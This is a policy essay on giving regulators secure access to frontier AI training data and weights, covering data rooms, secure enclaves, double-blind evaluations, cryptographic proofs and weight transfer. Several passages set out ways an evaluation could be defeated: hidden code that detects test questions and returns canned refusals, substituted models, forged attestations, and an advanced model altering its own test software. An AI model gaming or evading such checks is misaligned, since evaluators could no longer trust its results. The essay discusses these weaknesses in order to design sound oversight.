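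In July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence. According to CNA's *New York Times-led group asks court to sanction OpenAI*, OpenAI had told the court it had no tools to search its datasets and chat logs for copyrighted material. The newspapers say an OpenAI employee later testified that the company had run several searches for their content. *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026), an article the Times itself wrote and The Philadelphia Inquirer published, notes that most of the public transcript of that testimony is blacked out.

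OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026), and has said it limits access to chat logs to protect users' privacy. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the judge to reject the sanctions, which could stop it from using a sample of 20 million chats as evidence. The newspapers also claim that OpenAI deleted billions of relevant chats or made them unsearchable. If they are right, a sample of 20 million surviving chats can't show what the deleted ones contained.

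A regulator can't settle that dispute, but it can prepare for a developer that says a search is impossible. The examiner should ask both the company's lawyers and the engineers who maintain the data for a list of the searches that staff have already run on it. The newspapers say they learned of the earlier searches only by questioning an employee under oath, more than two years after the Times sued.

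## Secure data rooms and the Five Safes

The newspapers suing OpenAI had to search its training data on machines that OpenAI's engineers ran. Statistical offices also let outside researchers analyse records that nobody may take away, such as tax, health and school files. But these researchers work in a secure data room on a system that a trusted body runs, and someone checks every result before it leaves.

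### Five questions to settle together

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) began using a framework in 2003 to explain a planned research facility to its board. Researchers now call it the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, report that all of Britain's general-purpose government and academic data centers for health and social research describe their rules this way. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, set it out as five questions:

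- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: will the researchers handle it properly?
- Safe settings: does the facility prevent unauthorised use?
- Safe data: could someone identify a person from the data itself?
- Safe outputs: could the results reveal anything confidential?

Each "safe" is a scale, and a data owner doesn't need to be at the strictest end of all five. If ONS publishes a dataset on the internet, it can't control who uses it or why, so it has to remove nearly all identifying detail. In a secure room it can remove only names and similar identifiers, because it has vetted the users and isolated the computers, and will check the results.

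Desai and colleagues recommend answering each question separately, assuming the others can be dealt with, and then judging whether the five answers together are good enough. An AI agency could therefore decide that a search of training data is a legitimate project before anyone has built a room for it, but the agency couldn't start the search yet.

*Not fit for Purpose* (2020), a critique by Culnane and colleagues, objects that the framework has no objective standard for what counts as safe and encourages box-ticking. Green and Ritchie reply that the critics treat "safe" as an absolute when it is a matter of degree. They concede that organizations can misuse the framework, and mention a British government body that calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a label they consider meaningless. The lack of a standard is a bigger problem for a regulator than for a statistical office, because a developer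 could answer all five questions in its own favor and still claim to have followed the framework. The regulator would need to write down the minimum answer it will accept to each question.

### One researcher at the Secure Research Service

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether pupils who recently moved to a town are more likely to be excluded from school. She could use the ONS's Secure Research Service.

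She must first become an accredited researcher. ONS requires a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. She takes a free course on data security and safe results, passes an assessment and accepts a confidentiality declaration. Her name normally goes on a public register, and her accreditation lasts five years. Desai and colleagues warn against assuming that senior academics are more trustworthy. Their evidence is only the impressions of colleagues in several countries, but an AI agency would still be wise to require its most eminent experts to take the course.

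She can apply for her project at the same time. According to ONS, reviewers check that the project is feasible and ethical, the data's owner (here the Department for Education) has to approve it, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits it. If she wants to bring in other data, she has to list and justify every variable.

The most restricted datasets are available only in a safe room at an ONS office or in a SafePod, a small secure room usually at a university. For other datasets, ONS lets a researcher connect from her employer's office or from home if her employer has met its security standards. She may not connect from abroad, and may use her phone only to receive a login code. ONS monitors the service continuously and can suspend her for using the wrong access route. She can run any analysis within her project, but she can't copy the records or her results out of the system and has to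 ask ONS to release them.

### Checking a table

The researcher asks to release this table, which uses invented numbers:

| Pupils in the town | Excluded | Not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Lived there for more than a year | 23 | 640 |
| Arrived within the past year | 2 | 31 |

The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) sets a minimum count of 10 for most of its data, so the ONS checker blocks the cell with two pupils. Otherwise, a parent of one of those pupils could learn that exactly one other new arrival had been excluded, and in a small town might work out who.

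If the table also gave a total of 25 excluded pupils, anyone could subtract 23 to find the hidden number. The policy therefore requires researchers to recalculate totals from the numbers that remain. For some data on vulnerable children, they may also have to hide the next smallest number.

Suppose the researcher removes the second row, and ONS releases the first. A month later, a colleague asks to release a table for all pupils in the town, which shows 25 excluded and 671 not excluded. Every number in both tables is well above 10, but anyone who has both can subtract 23 from 25 and 640 from 671 to recover the removed row. To prevent this, the checker has to compare each request with earlier releases, including those from other projects. The policy has a rule for regressions (statistical models that relate one variable to others) that blocks successive results whose samples differ by fewer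 than 10 observations.

Little research supports the threshold of 10. Ritchie (2022) writes that it is popular because it is a round number and other organisations use it. A simple analysis at ONS in the early 2000s, now lost, suggested that opportunities for subtraction fall quickly once the threshold rises above five or six.

ONS therefore uses the number as a starting point. A researcher can argue that a smaller count is harmless, and the data's owner decides whether to allow it. Desai and colleagues call this principles-based checking and consider it safer and more efficient than fixed rules, which can block harmless results and let through harmful ones. They add that it works only if both the researcher and the checker understand the rules, and they want researchers to share the data owner's goals. An examiner and a developer may not share any goals, so fixed rules would probably suit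 them better, even if those rules sometimes block a harmless result.

### Waiting times and breaches

In July 2026 the service had 868 current projects and 149 listed datasets, according to ONS. ADR UK, a partnership that helps fund the service, reports in *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* that there are over 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of whom are active at any time.

In the year to September 2026, half of project applications took more than 50 working days to approve, including the time researchers spent answering questions. After approval, the median wait for the data was another 17 working days, bringing the total to about three months. Checking each set of results before release then adds a week or more. In one notice, ONS gave five working days for a check, starting again whenever the researcher answers a query. In another, issued during a period of high demand, it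 asked researchers to allow at least 10.

Those waits would be too long for an AI examination. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days. An agency that began vetting its examiners when a model appeared might not get them into the room until just before the next release, so it should vet them and agree on the room's rules in advance.

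ONS's quarterly figures don't cover breaches, so they can't be used to work out how often researchers break the rules. Desai and colleagues call accidental breaches almost non-existent, but they give no count, and one of them, Ritchie, helped develop the framework. They write that most errors by academic users are unintentional, and that the next largest group comes from researchers who ignore inconvenient rules but don't want to identify anyone. They know of no statistical office that has prosecuted a researcher, and think that losing access or funding is a more effective threat.

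This record is encouraging for training data, but it is weak evidence about how safe weights would be. Few people would pay an academic to steal school records, but a rival company or a foreign intelligence service might pay a great deal for a frontier model, so an agency has to plan for an examiner who intends to steal it.

### Source code rooms in court

American courts use a different kind of room when one company in a lawsuit needs to read another's source code. Judges and lawyers often adapt a model order from the federal court for Northern California. Under it, the owner puts the code on a computer with no network connection in a secured room, often at its lawyers' office. The other side's lawyers and approved experts can read and search the code during business hours but can't copy it to a drive.

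If the readers need part of the code for a court filing or an expert report, they can ask for a limited number of printed pages. The owner can object to the amount, and if the two sides can't agree, the judge decides. The owner may also watch the readers, but only to make sure they don't copy or record the code.

Unlike researchers at ONS, the readers work in a room that their opponent controls. Their main protection is the judge, who can order the owner to hand over the pages and penalise it for obstruction. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement for training and filtering code, which experts can read. It would work badly for weights, because nobody can learn much by reading them and examiners have to run the model.

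### Training data and weights

Applied to AI, the five questions fit training data fairly well and weights less well.

| Question | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Is the project appropriate? | Yes, if the search tests a written claim about the data | Yes, if the public product can't answer the question |
| Can the agency trust the people? | Vetting and training like those for researchers | Stricter vetting, because a stolen copy would be so valuable |
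| Does the room prevent misuse? | It needs storage and search tools for many terabytes | It needs enough specialised chips to run the model, cut off from the internet |
| How much detail can the custodian remove? | Names and addresses, but not the passages under examination | Almost none, because removing weights changes the model |
| Can results leave safely? | Counts usually can; someone has to read any quoted passages | Test scores usually can; activations and large sets of answers may not |

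A minimum-count rule protects people in the training data, but it would sometimes produce the wrong result in an examination. Suppose an examiner finds that two documents on nerve agents got past the developer's filter. A minimum of 10 would keep her from reporting the kind of failure she was sent to find. The same rule would let her release the percentage of training text that is computer code, because that figure is calculated from billions of documents, even though it might be very useful to a competitor. The agency should apply the minimum only to counts of people and write separate rules for trade secrets and dangerous material.

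There is no accepted minimum for activations. A large model might compute 10,000 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes each, one layer's activations for a million tokens would be 20 gigabytes, far too much for a checker to read. Activations can also reveal the weights. If a step in the model only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, someone who has the step's inputs and outputs can solve for the weights using simultaneous equations. With 10,000 inputs, about 10,000 suitably varied tokens would be enough in principle, though rounding would make the answer less exact.

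A model's answers can leak information too. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the public API. Someone with enough answers can also train another model to imitate the original without learning any of its weights.

Data centers have had trouble checking even the small models that their own researchers train. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that none of the centers studied had mature methods for checking a trained model, which is too complex for a person to inspect. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes software that attacks a model before release to see whether it gives away its training data. One common attack, membership inference, is an attempt to guess whether a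 particular record was in that data.

If the attack fails, the model may be safe or the attack may have been too weak. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. For a model trained on 1,000 people's records, the test would flag about one person by chance even if the model leaked nothing. Two or three flags wouldn't stand out, so the test could miss a leak that affects several people. Brännvall and colleagues want developers of such tests to try them first on models with known leaks and report the smallest leak the tests can detect. All these methods protect the people in the training data. An AI agency would also need to protect the weights.

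ONS avoids the problem by forbidding researchers to bring machine learning models into its service or take them out. However, *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) points out that other scientists can't reproduce results if the trained model has to stay inside. An AI agency could ban only taking models out. An examiner could then train a probe in the room, leave it there, and take out only its accuracy score. But she would still need to bring in software and test questions, and a developer that inspected everything brought in would see the questions before the test.

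For weights, a limit on volume may be the closest equivalent to a minimum count. If no more than 10 megabytes could leave the room each day, copying two terabytes would take over 500 years. The limit would have to cover the whole examination team, since several people could each take a part. A volume limit wouldn't protect a training method that fits on one page. Ten megabytes is about 2.5 million tokens of text, so a few weeks of answers might be enough to train a smaller model to imitate the original on a narrow subject. The agency should therefore limit full answers more strictly than scores, much as the court limits printed pages.

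### Who approves what leaves the room

The Five Safes framework doesn't specify who should answer its five questions. At ONS, several bodies share the work. A government department owns the data, ONS runs the room and checks the results, and the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments* describes a panel that oversees the accreditation of researchers and data centers. Researchers usually study pupils, patients or businesses, who have no say in what the researchers may release.

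In an AI examination, the company that owns the artifacts is also the subject of the findings. Secure data rooms usually block results to prevent disclosure, which the Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) defines as someone learning something new about a person or organisation from released data. By that definition, every useful finding about a developer is a disclosure, so a developer that checked the examiner's results under the ordinary rules could block all the useful ones.

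Even public data owners have mixed motives. Desai and colleagues list results critical of the data's owner among the harder cases for project approval. The Department for Education's publication rules vary by dataset. Researchers using data it has linked with Ministry of Justice records must show both departments their publications two weeks in advance, but may publish all their findings as long as they comply with the agreement and the law. For data on children in need, they need written consent to publish their analysis unless the agreement already covers it.

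ONS officers also check that results fit the aims of the project, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. That check is reasonable for a study of school exclusions, but an AI agency shouldn't let anyone block a result for being off topic. An examiner testing a chatbot's refusals might find signs that staff deleted logs, and would need to report them.

A regulator could give the job of approving releases to the developer, the agency or a neutral officer.

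| Who approves releases | Main advantage | Main danger | How a failure might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | It knows best which details would help a thief or competitor | It blocks or delays unwelcome findings | It refuses unfavorable results more often than favorable ones in the same format |
| The agency | The developer can't suppress evidence | Examiners underrate trade secrets or release too much | Confidential details turn up outside the agency |
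| A neutral officer | Neither side can decide alone | The officer lacks expertise, or comes to depend on one side | One side wins nearly every dispute, or decisions take weeks |

If the developer decides which results to release, the agency should record whether each result was favorable or unfavorable to the developer. Suppose the developer releases 38 of 40 favorable results but only 28 of 40 unfavorable ones. If it were treating both kinds alike, a gap that large would occur less than about 1% of the time. The agency would then have grounds to demand the refused results, but it would already have lost time. Examiners might also stop asking for results they expected the developer to refuse, and the count would miss those.

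Having the agency approve releases is best for independence, and its approval would be enough for most test scores and counts. The developer's strongest objection is to releasing activations and other material that could help someone rebuild the model, because a released file can't be recalled. The agency's own examiners may be too eager to use this material to judge fairly the risk of releasing it.

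A neutral officer would be most useful for that material. The officer should be able to refuse a release only for written reasons, for example because it would expose personal data, help someone reconstruct the weights or give instructions for a weapon. Harm to the developer's reputation shouldn't be a valid reason. The developer could have two working days to object before the officer decides. For routine results, hardware that releases only the output of a program both sides have approved could do some of the officer's work.

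A refusal should restrict only where the result can go, so the examiner and her superiors should still be able to read it in the room and use it to decide what to investigate next. The officer should store a copy that the developer can't alter and give the examiner its hash, so that a court can later confirm it is reading the same file.

The officer would also have to keep records of what the examiner did in the room. Data centers monitor their users, and Desai and colleagues consider electronic logs more effective than cameras, which staff seldom watch. But if the developer could read those logs, it would learn every search and test question the examiner used. The developer should see them only if the officer finds signs of copying.

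Few people understand frontier models well enough to work as release officers, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Under the Californian court's model order, people who read another company's code may have to stay out of related patent work until two years after the case ends. An agency could similarly bar its release officers for two years from working for any developer they had dealt with, though it would probably have to pay them more.

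## Sealed computing environments

A sealed computing environment keeps an examiner's questions secret from the developer, which could read them if it checked what she brought into a data room. The developer loads weights that the agency can't see, the agency loads questions that the developer can't see, and the machine runs only a program that both have approved. Engineers call the protected part of the machine a secure enclave.

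### What the chip can prove

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a company they don't fully trust. That company could read a customer's data in memory, or run a different program from the one the customer sent and return false results.

The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory to prevent snooping. It creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. To expose a swapped program, the chip also produces an attestation. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, and the chip signs the hashes. The chip derives its signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

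A hash shows that the enclave is running a particular program but not what the program does. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for the software to have public source code that anyone can compile into an identical file. The examiner can compile it herself and compare the hashes, or rely on somebody who has. She can't do this for the lowest layers of software, inside the processor, because Intel and AMD keep that code closed. But those layers are the same for every customer, so a developer can't get a special version for one examination.

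### One test, step by step

An agency that wants to test an unreleased model with 500 secret questions about cyberattacks could follow a procedure that Trask and colleagues built around PySyft. PySyft is open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined that handles requests and approvals between organisations.

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs them, and the agency prepares its questions and scoring code. Each can give the other a mock version with the right format and invented contents, to help in writing compatible code. Nobody has to trust anybody yet, because no secret has moved.
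2. One side supplies the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special privilege. Both sides have to trust whoever runs the building not to tamper with the hardware.
3. Each side asks for an attestation and includes a fresh random number in the request, so that nobody can answer with an old report. Both have to trust the chip makers, as well as any outside service that checks the signatures for them.
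4. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. An owner can black out secret parts, and software then checks that these use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both sides have to trust that the list has no gaps and that their reviewers would notice a dangerous line.
5. The two sides send in the weights and questions, encrypted so that only the enclave they checked can read them. The developer can also load encrypted weights earlier and release the key at this point. Both now depend on the chip and the approved code to keep their secrets.
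6. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the two sides chose in advance, and shuts down. The agency still has to trust the developer to have supplied the right model.

The questions stay secret, but the developer can veto the program that sends them to the model, which limits the examiner's independence. To change her method after seeing the first answers, she may need new approval. The agency could avoid this by getting approval once for a general program that sends any text to the model and returns the answers, within output rules like those of a data room. The developer also shouldn't host the enclave, because it could then switch the machine off during the examination.

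Blacked-out code is a further risk. The list of permitted functions stops this code from sending the agency's questions out, but the code could still recognise a question about cyberattacks and return a prepared refusal, using only ordinary arithmetic. Volkswagen's software similarly cheated on emissions tests without contacting anyone. The agency should therefore ask to read the blacked-out code in a source code room before approving it.

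### From stand-ins to real secrets

Early uses of PySyft protected only the data of the companies being studied. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, four outside researchers used it in 2023 to study logs from LinkedIn and the video site DailyMotion without seeing the raw records. The software ran on the companies' cloud systems.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, let an outside evaluator use PySyft to search a private training set of over 200,000 documents for those about three fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous germs. The search found 79 percent of the known documents about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, but only 57 percent of those about influenza and 60 percent of those about RSV, a respiratory virus. Only 11 percent of the documents it returned for RSV were relevant. EleutherAI inspected the results before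 releasing a summary, and deferred the problem of proving that a developer had supplied the data it promised.

In 2024, OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic tested an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own, and AISI supplied five rows from a biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret at stake. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the program took only 71 seconds of that time.

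In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for two separate tests. AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime and weapons of mass destruction. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator saw the weights and that Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers.

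Trask and colleagues describe the machine as a Google Cloud computer with an Intel processor and a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Their estimate of less than 5 percent extra computing comes from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than a measurement in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main burden, but they don't give the hours or the cost.

According to MINT Research, AVERI graded the answers from its own test and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score for Gemini, so the public can learn something about the method from the pilots, but not about the model. The model was in any case a small, cheap one that Google had released a year earlier. AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers.

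The US government is studying the same method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (27 March 2026) announces a research agreement under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and OpenMined will work on evaluations in which the data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential. The research will inform voluntary standards, but the agreement doesn't give CAISI access to any developer's model.

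### What the evaluators took on trust

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report, which they also signed, supports a weaker claim.

Google runs Gemini with some proprietary functions, and the team judged that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and the list of permitted functions didn't cover all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. The source code for the enclave's operating system is public, and outside experts have validated the build process, but outsiders can't compile an identical copy because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report.

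Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. That is less reassuring when the provider is not independent of the developer, and here Google owned the model, wrote some of the uninspected code, ran the data center and vouched for the attestation. The pilots are good evidence that two organisations can agree on a sealed test and keep the questions from leaking into training data by accident, but weak evidence that the arrangement would stop a developer determined to read the questions. A regulator could get stronger protection by renting the machine from another company and checking the chip's signature itself.

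### Larger models and deeper access

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one chip, but a trillion-weight model, at two terabytes, would need at least 25 such chips. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, noted that the available technology couldn't yet combine several graphics chips. In a presentation on analysing how people use AI, Google (2026) reported that its production enclaves for this work still used ordinary processors and a model with four billion weights, and called models above 20 billion weights a significant challenge.

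Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has since run a much larger model in a sealed environment. It ran GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips and attached vllm-lens, an AISI tool that copies a model's activations as the model runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) published the timings below in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, sells the platform that Pour Demain used. The last column gives the separate results for GLM-5.1.

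| Setup | Unsealed | Sealed | Added time | Added time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Instructions sent one at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
| Instructions sent one at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Sealing slows a model down mainly because the processor has to encrypt the data it exchanges with the graphics chips. Normally the software records all the instructions for producing a token and replays them with a single command. Vllm-lens has to run its own code at each layer, which prevents this, so the processor sends hundreds of separate instructions for each token.

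Most of the delay comes from how the tool reads activations rather than from the sealing. Even on an unsealed machine, an examiner using the tool waits about 3.5 times as long as in ordinary operation, and sealing raises that to almost five times. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could use the slow method only for the layers the examiner wants to read. But an agency could probably accept the current delay, since a test that ordinarily takes an hour would take almost five.

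In 2024, Trask and colleagues warned that when a model runs on a large cluster of connected machines, the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details of the model. The 2026 technical report still lists encrypted clusters as a next step.

### Physical access

Whoever runs the machine has physical access to it. In 2025 several academic teams, including one from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that a person with such access and inexpensive equipment could defeat the protections in current Intel and AMD server chips, and in some cases forge attestations. Intel and AMD replied that they hadn't designed these protections to withstand physical attacks.

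That reply is reasonable for a customer who worries about hackers and rents a machine in a well-guarded data center, but it doesn't help a regulator much if the company under examination employs the guards. A developer that extracted a chip's signing secrets could produce a valid-looking attestation for a program that never ran. It could then read the questions or change the answers, and the agency would see nothing wrong in the attestation report.

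A neutral data center is the better place for the machine, because moving it to the agency's building would shift the risk to the developer, whose weights the agency's staff could then try to extract. Both sides could inspect the machine, put their own seals on its cage and keep copies of the entry log and camera recordings. A broken seal or an unexplained visit would give them a reason to reject the test even if the attestation appeared valid.

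Software flaws are easier to handle than physical ones, which can last as long as the chip because the manufacturer may not be able to fix them with an update. An examiner can refuse any enclave whose attestation shows outdated software. *Attestable Audits* includes the enclave's base software in its measurements so that auditors can reject a version once someone finds a weakness in it.

### The tested file and the model in service

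The attestation covers the software that loads when the enclave starts, but not the weights, which load later. The approved program should therefore hash the weights and include the hash in the signed result. The agency can then prove which file it tested and which program it used.

Testing a model in a sealed environment doesn't prove that customers get their answers from the same file, because the developer could keep another version in service. The agency therefore still needs the deposited hash and the comparisons with the public product that it would use in any developer-hosted test.

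Developers could close much of this gap by also serving customers from attested machines. An examiner with a customer account could then request an attestation and compare its hash of the weights with the one from the test. This would cost a developer more than sealing a single examination, since even 5 to 7 percent extra computing is expensive across a whole business. The developer would also have physical access to all those machines. The check would not cover models that only employees use, such as the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, unless the developer sealed its internal machines as well.

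An attestation can also become outdated during a test, because the enclave measures each layer as it loads. Trask and colleagues warn that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the chip had signed the hashes, and a model that found a way to do this might also go unnoticed. They speculate that if an advanced model altered its own test software, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop, but this might not happen if the model made the change after the software was measured. When the model under test is good at breaking into software, the program should measure itself again at the end, and the examiner should keep her log outside the enclave.

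### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Cryptography can let an examiner check a computation without trusting the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof, a file showing that a particular answer came from the committed weights and the examiner's question. The examiner can check the proof on her own computer in seconds. The developer cannot forge a proof by opening up the machine, because the proof relies on mathematics rather than on a secret inside a chip.

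The main drawback for an examiner is that the developer has to see the questions to run the model. Other kinds of encryption let a company compute on questions it can't read, but they are far too slow for a large model.

Producing the proof also takes a long time. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. An ordinary run on a passage of the same length takes about a second or less, so the proof took roughly a thousand times as long. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a trillion weights would need about 19 hours per proof, and proving 500 answers would take one machine more than a year, or 100 machines four days. This rough estimate uses an older method. Newer methods may be faster, and many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but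 the long reasoning that current models write would make the proofs take longer.

The examiner could reduce the work by asking for proofs of only some answers. The developer would have to hand over all 500 answers first, so that it couldn't change them after learning which ones she had picked. If 25 were false, proofs for 59 random answers would give her at least a 95 percent chance of catching one. She could also use proofs to confirm that the developer fine-tuned the model on her examples. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) cites a 2025 method for this.

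Proofs might be most useful for checking whether the replies customers receive come from the committed weights, a question that enclaves leave open. An examiner could use an ordinary customer account, pick a few replies at random, and require the developer to prove that each one came from those weights. The developer wouldn't need special chips to serve customers, but it would have to keep the inputs and settings behind each reply until the examiner had chosen. It would also have to account for rounding, because proof systems usually convert a model's numbers to integers, and the small differences could make a genuine reply fail the check.

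## Moving weights and data to the agency

An agency that takes a copy of the model depends on the developer mainly at the handover. If the developer instead proves its answers with cryptography, the agency still relies on it to keep the records and agree to run the proofs.

### The case for a copy

An agency with its own copy of a model can keep its tests secret from the developer. If the model runs on the agency's machines, the developer can't see whether examiners are testing it on cyberattacks or nerve agents, and therefore can't train its next model on their questions.

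The agency can also repeat its tests later. If it examines a model in October and researchers publish a new way to get past refusals in March, it can try the method on the October model even if the developer has withdrawn that model. Had it held a copy, the agency could also have tested the research model that OpenAI locked away after the attack on Hugging Face. If a developer disputes a finding in court, the developer's experts can run the same tests on a file with the same hash.

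With its own copy of the weights, the agency also doesn't need permission for each test. This protects its access only to models it already has. A copy of Mythos 5 would have let Britain's AISI keep studying that model after its relations with Anthropic cooled, but it wouldn't have given AISI the newer Mythos 5.1.

An agency that held a closed model's weights could also run API-TAIL, the test for secretly substituted models, on the public product every day.

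Examiners can answer almost every question without a copy of the weights and data, and developers can object to a transfer on that ground. The reason to transfer a copy is therefore to keep the developer from watching, interrupting or refusing the examiners' tests.

### From the package to the last backup

A transfer takes seven steps.

1. The agency and the developer define the package. Besides the weights and the code that runs them, examiners need the product's settings and standing instructions, the tools the model can use, and the filters that screen requests and answers, which are often separate models with weights of their own. The agency should ask for a version with reduced safeguards too, and for a few hundred prompts with the developer's recorded answers and probabilities, so that it can check the installation.
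2. The developer ships the package. It encrypts the files, sends them over a secure line or by courier, and sends the key separately.
3. The agency checks the hashes. If the developer computed them on the day of shipment, a match proves only that nothing changed on the way. The agency should compare them with hashes that the developer deposited when it released the model.
4. Engineers install the model. Their chips may differ from the developer's, since Google, for example, serves Gemini mainly on chips of its own design. The developer's engineers will probably have to help, and the agency should close their accounts before testing begins.
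5. Examiners confirm that the copy behaves like the live system. They run the prompts with recorded answers and compare the probabilities, which should agree closely but not exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. Then they compare the copy's refusals with the public product's. If the copy refuses less often, the package may be missing a filter.
6. The agency restricts access. It names the people who may run the model, requires two of them to be present whenever anyone moves a file, and closes each account when its holder's work ends.
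7. The agency returns or destroys the copy on an agreed date. If it kept the file only in encrypted form, destroying every copy of the key makes the backups unreadable too.

The developer can't verify the last step because it can't tell whether someone made another copy, so it has to rely on the agency's logs and a signed statement. Public records law may also restrict deletion. American federal agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved, so the agreement should settle in advance whether a model's weights count as a record.

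### Sending and running Mistral Large 4

An open model makes a good example because its size is public. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026 and gives the total as 1.05 trillion. The main version stores each weight in one byte, so it takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit line carries 10 billion bits a second, so the transfer would take 840 seconds, or 14 minutes.

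Transferring training data would take longer but would still be feasible. Forty terabytes of text would take about nine hours on the same line, and the hundreds of terabytes that OpenAI made available to the newspapers' lawyers would take two days or more.

Running the model is much harder. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parts for each token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, each token uses four of the model's 128 specialized subnetworks, plus a shared one that is always active. Only about 50 billion weights are therefore used at a time. But the next token may need a different four subnetworks, so all of them have to stay in memory.

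Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026) compares servers that might hold the model, based on the chip makers' specifications and the guide to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. It lists the full version at 1.06 terabytes, slightly more than the simple calculation gives.

| Server with eight chips | Total memory | Left after loading the full version | What the vLLM guide confirms |
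|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,128 GB | about 70 GB | Full version, but only across two servers |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,440 GB | about 380 GB | Compressed version on one server |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,100 GB | about 1,040 GB | Full version on one server |
| AMD MI350X | 2,300 GB | about 1,240 GB | Full version on one server |

Eight H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can barely hold the weights. Running the model also takes memory for each active conversation, which can be as long as a million tokens. An agency using H200s would therefore have to buy or rent 16.

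Digital Matters estimates that renting enough hardware would cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. An examiner could buy 3,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each through Mistral's own API for about $13, so almost all of the agency's rent would pay for control over the tests. The agency could rent the server only for the weeks of an examination, but the weights would then be on a third party's machines.

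The hardware also quickly becomes too small. The previous model, Mistral Large 3, had 675 billion weights, and vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* lists eight H200 chips as enough to run the full version. An agency that bought a server with those eight chips in December 2025 would have needed a second one by October 2026.

The agency could examine a compressed version instead to fit its budget, but it might then find weaknesses that customers never encounter or miss abilities that are available to them. Mistral publishes a compressed version that takes up about 610 gigabytes, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), and reports no loss of accuracy on the tests it lists. But vLLM's *Mistral Large 3* warns that the compressed version of the earlier model did worse on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens.

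### A copy that falls behind

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 to customers on 6 October. State authorities were among those testing the model before the weights came out, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. The weights Mistral released 23 days after the preview opened were different from the preview's, because the company had continued training.

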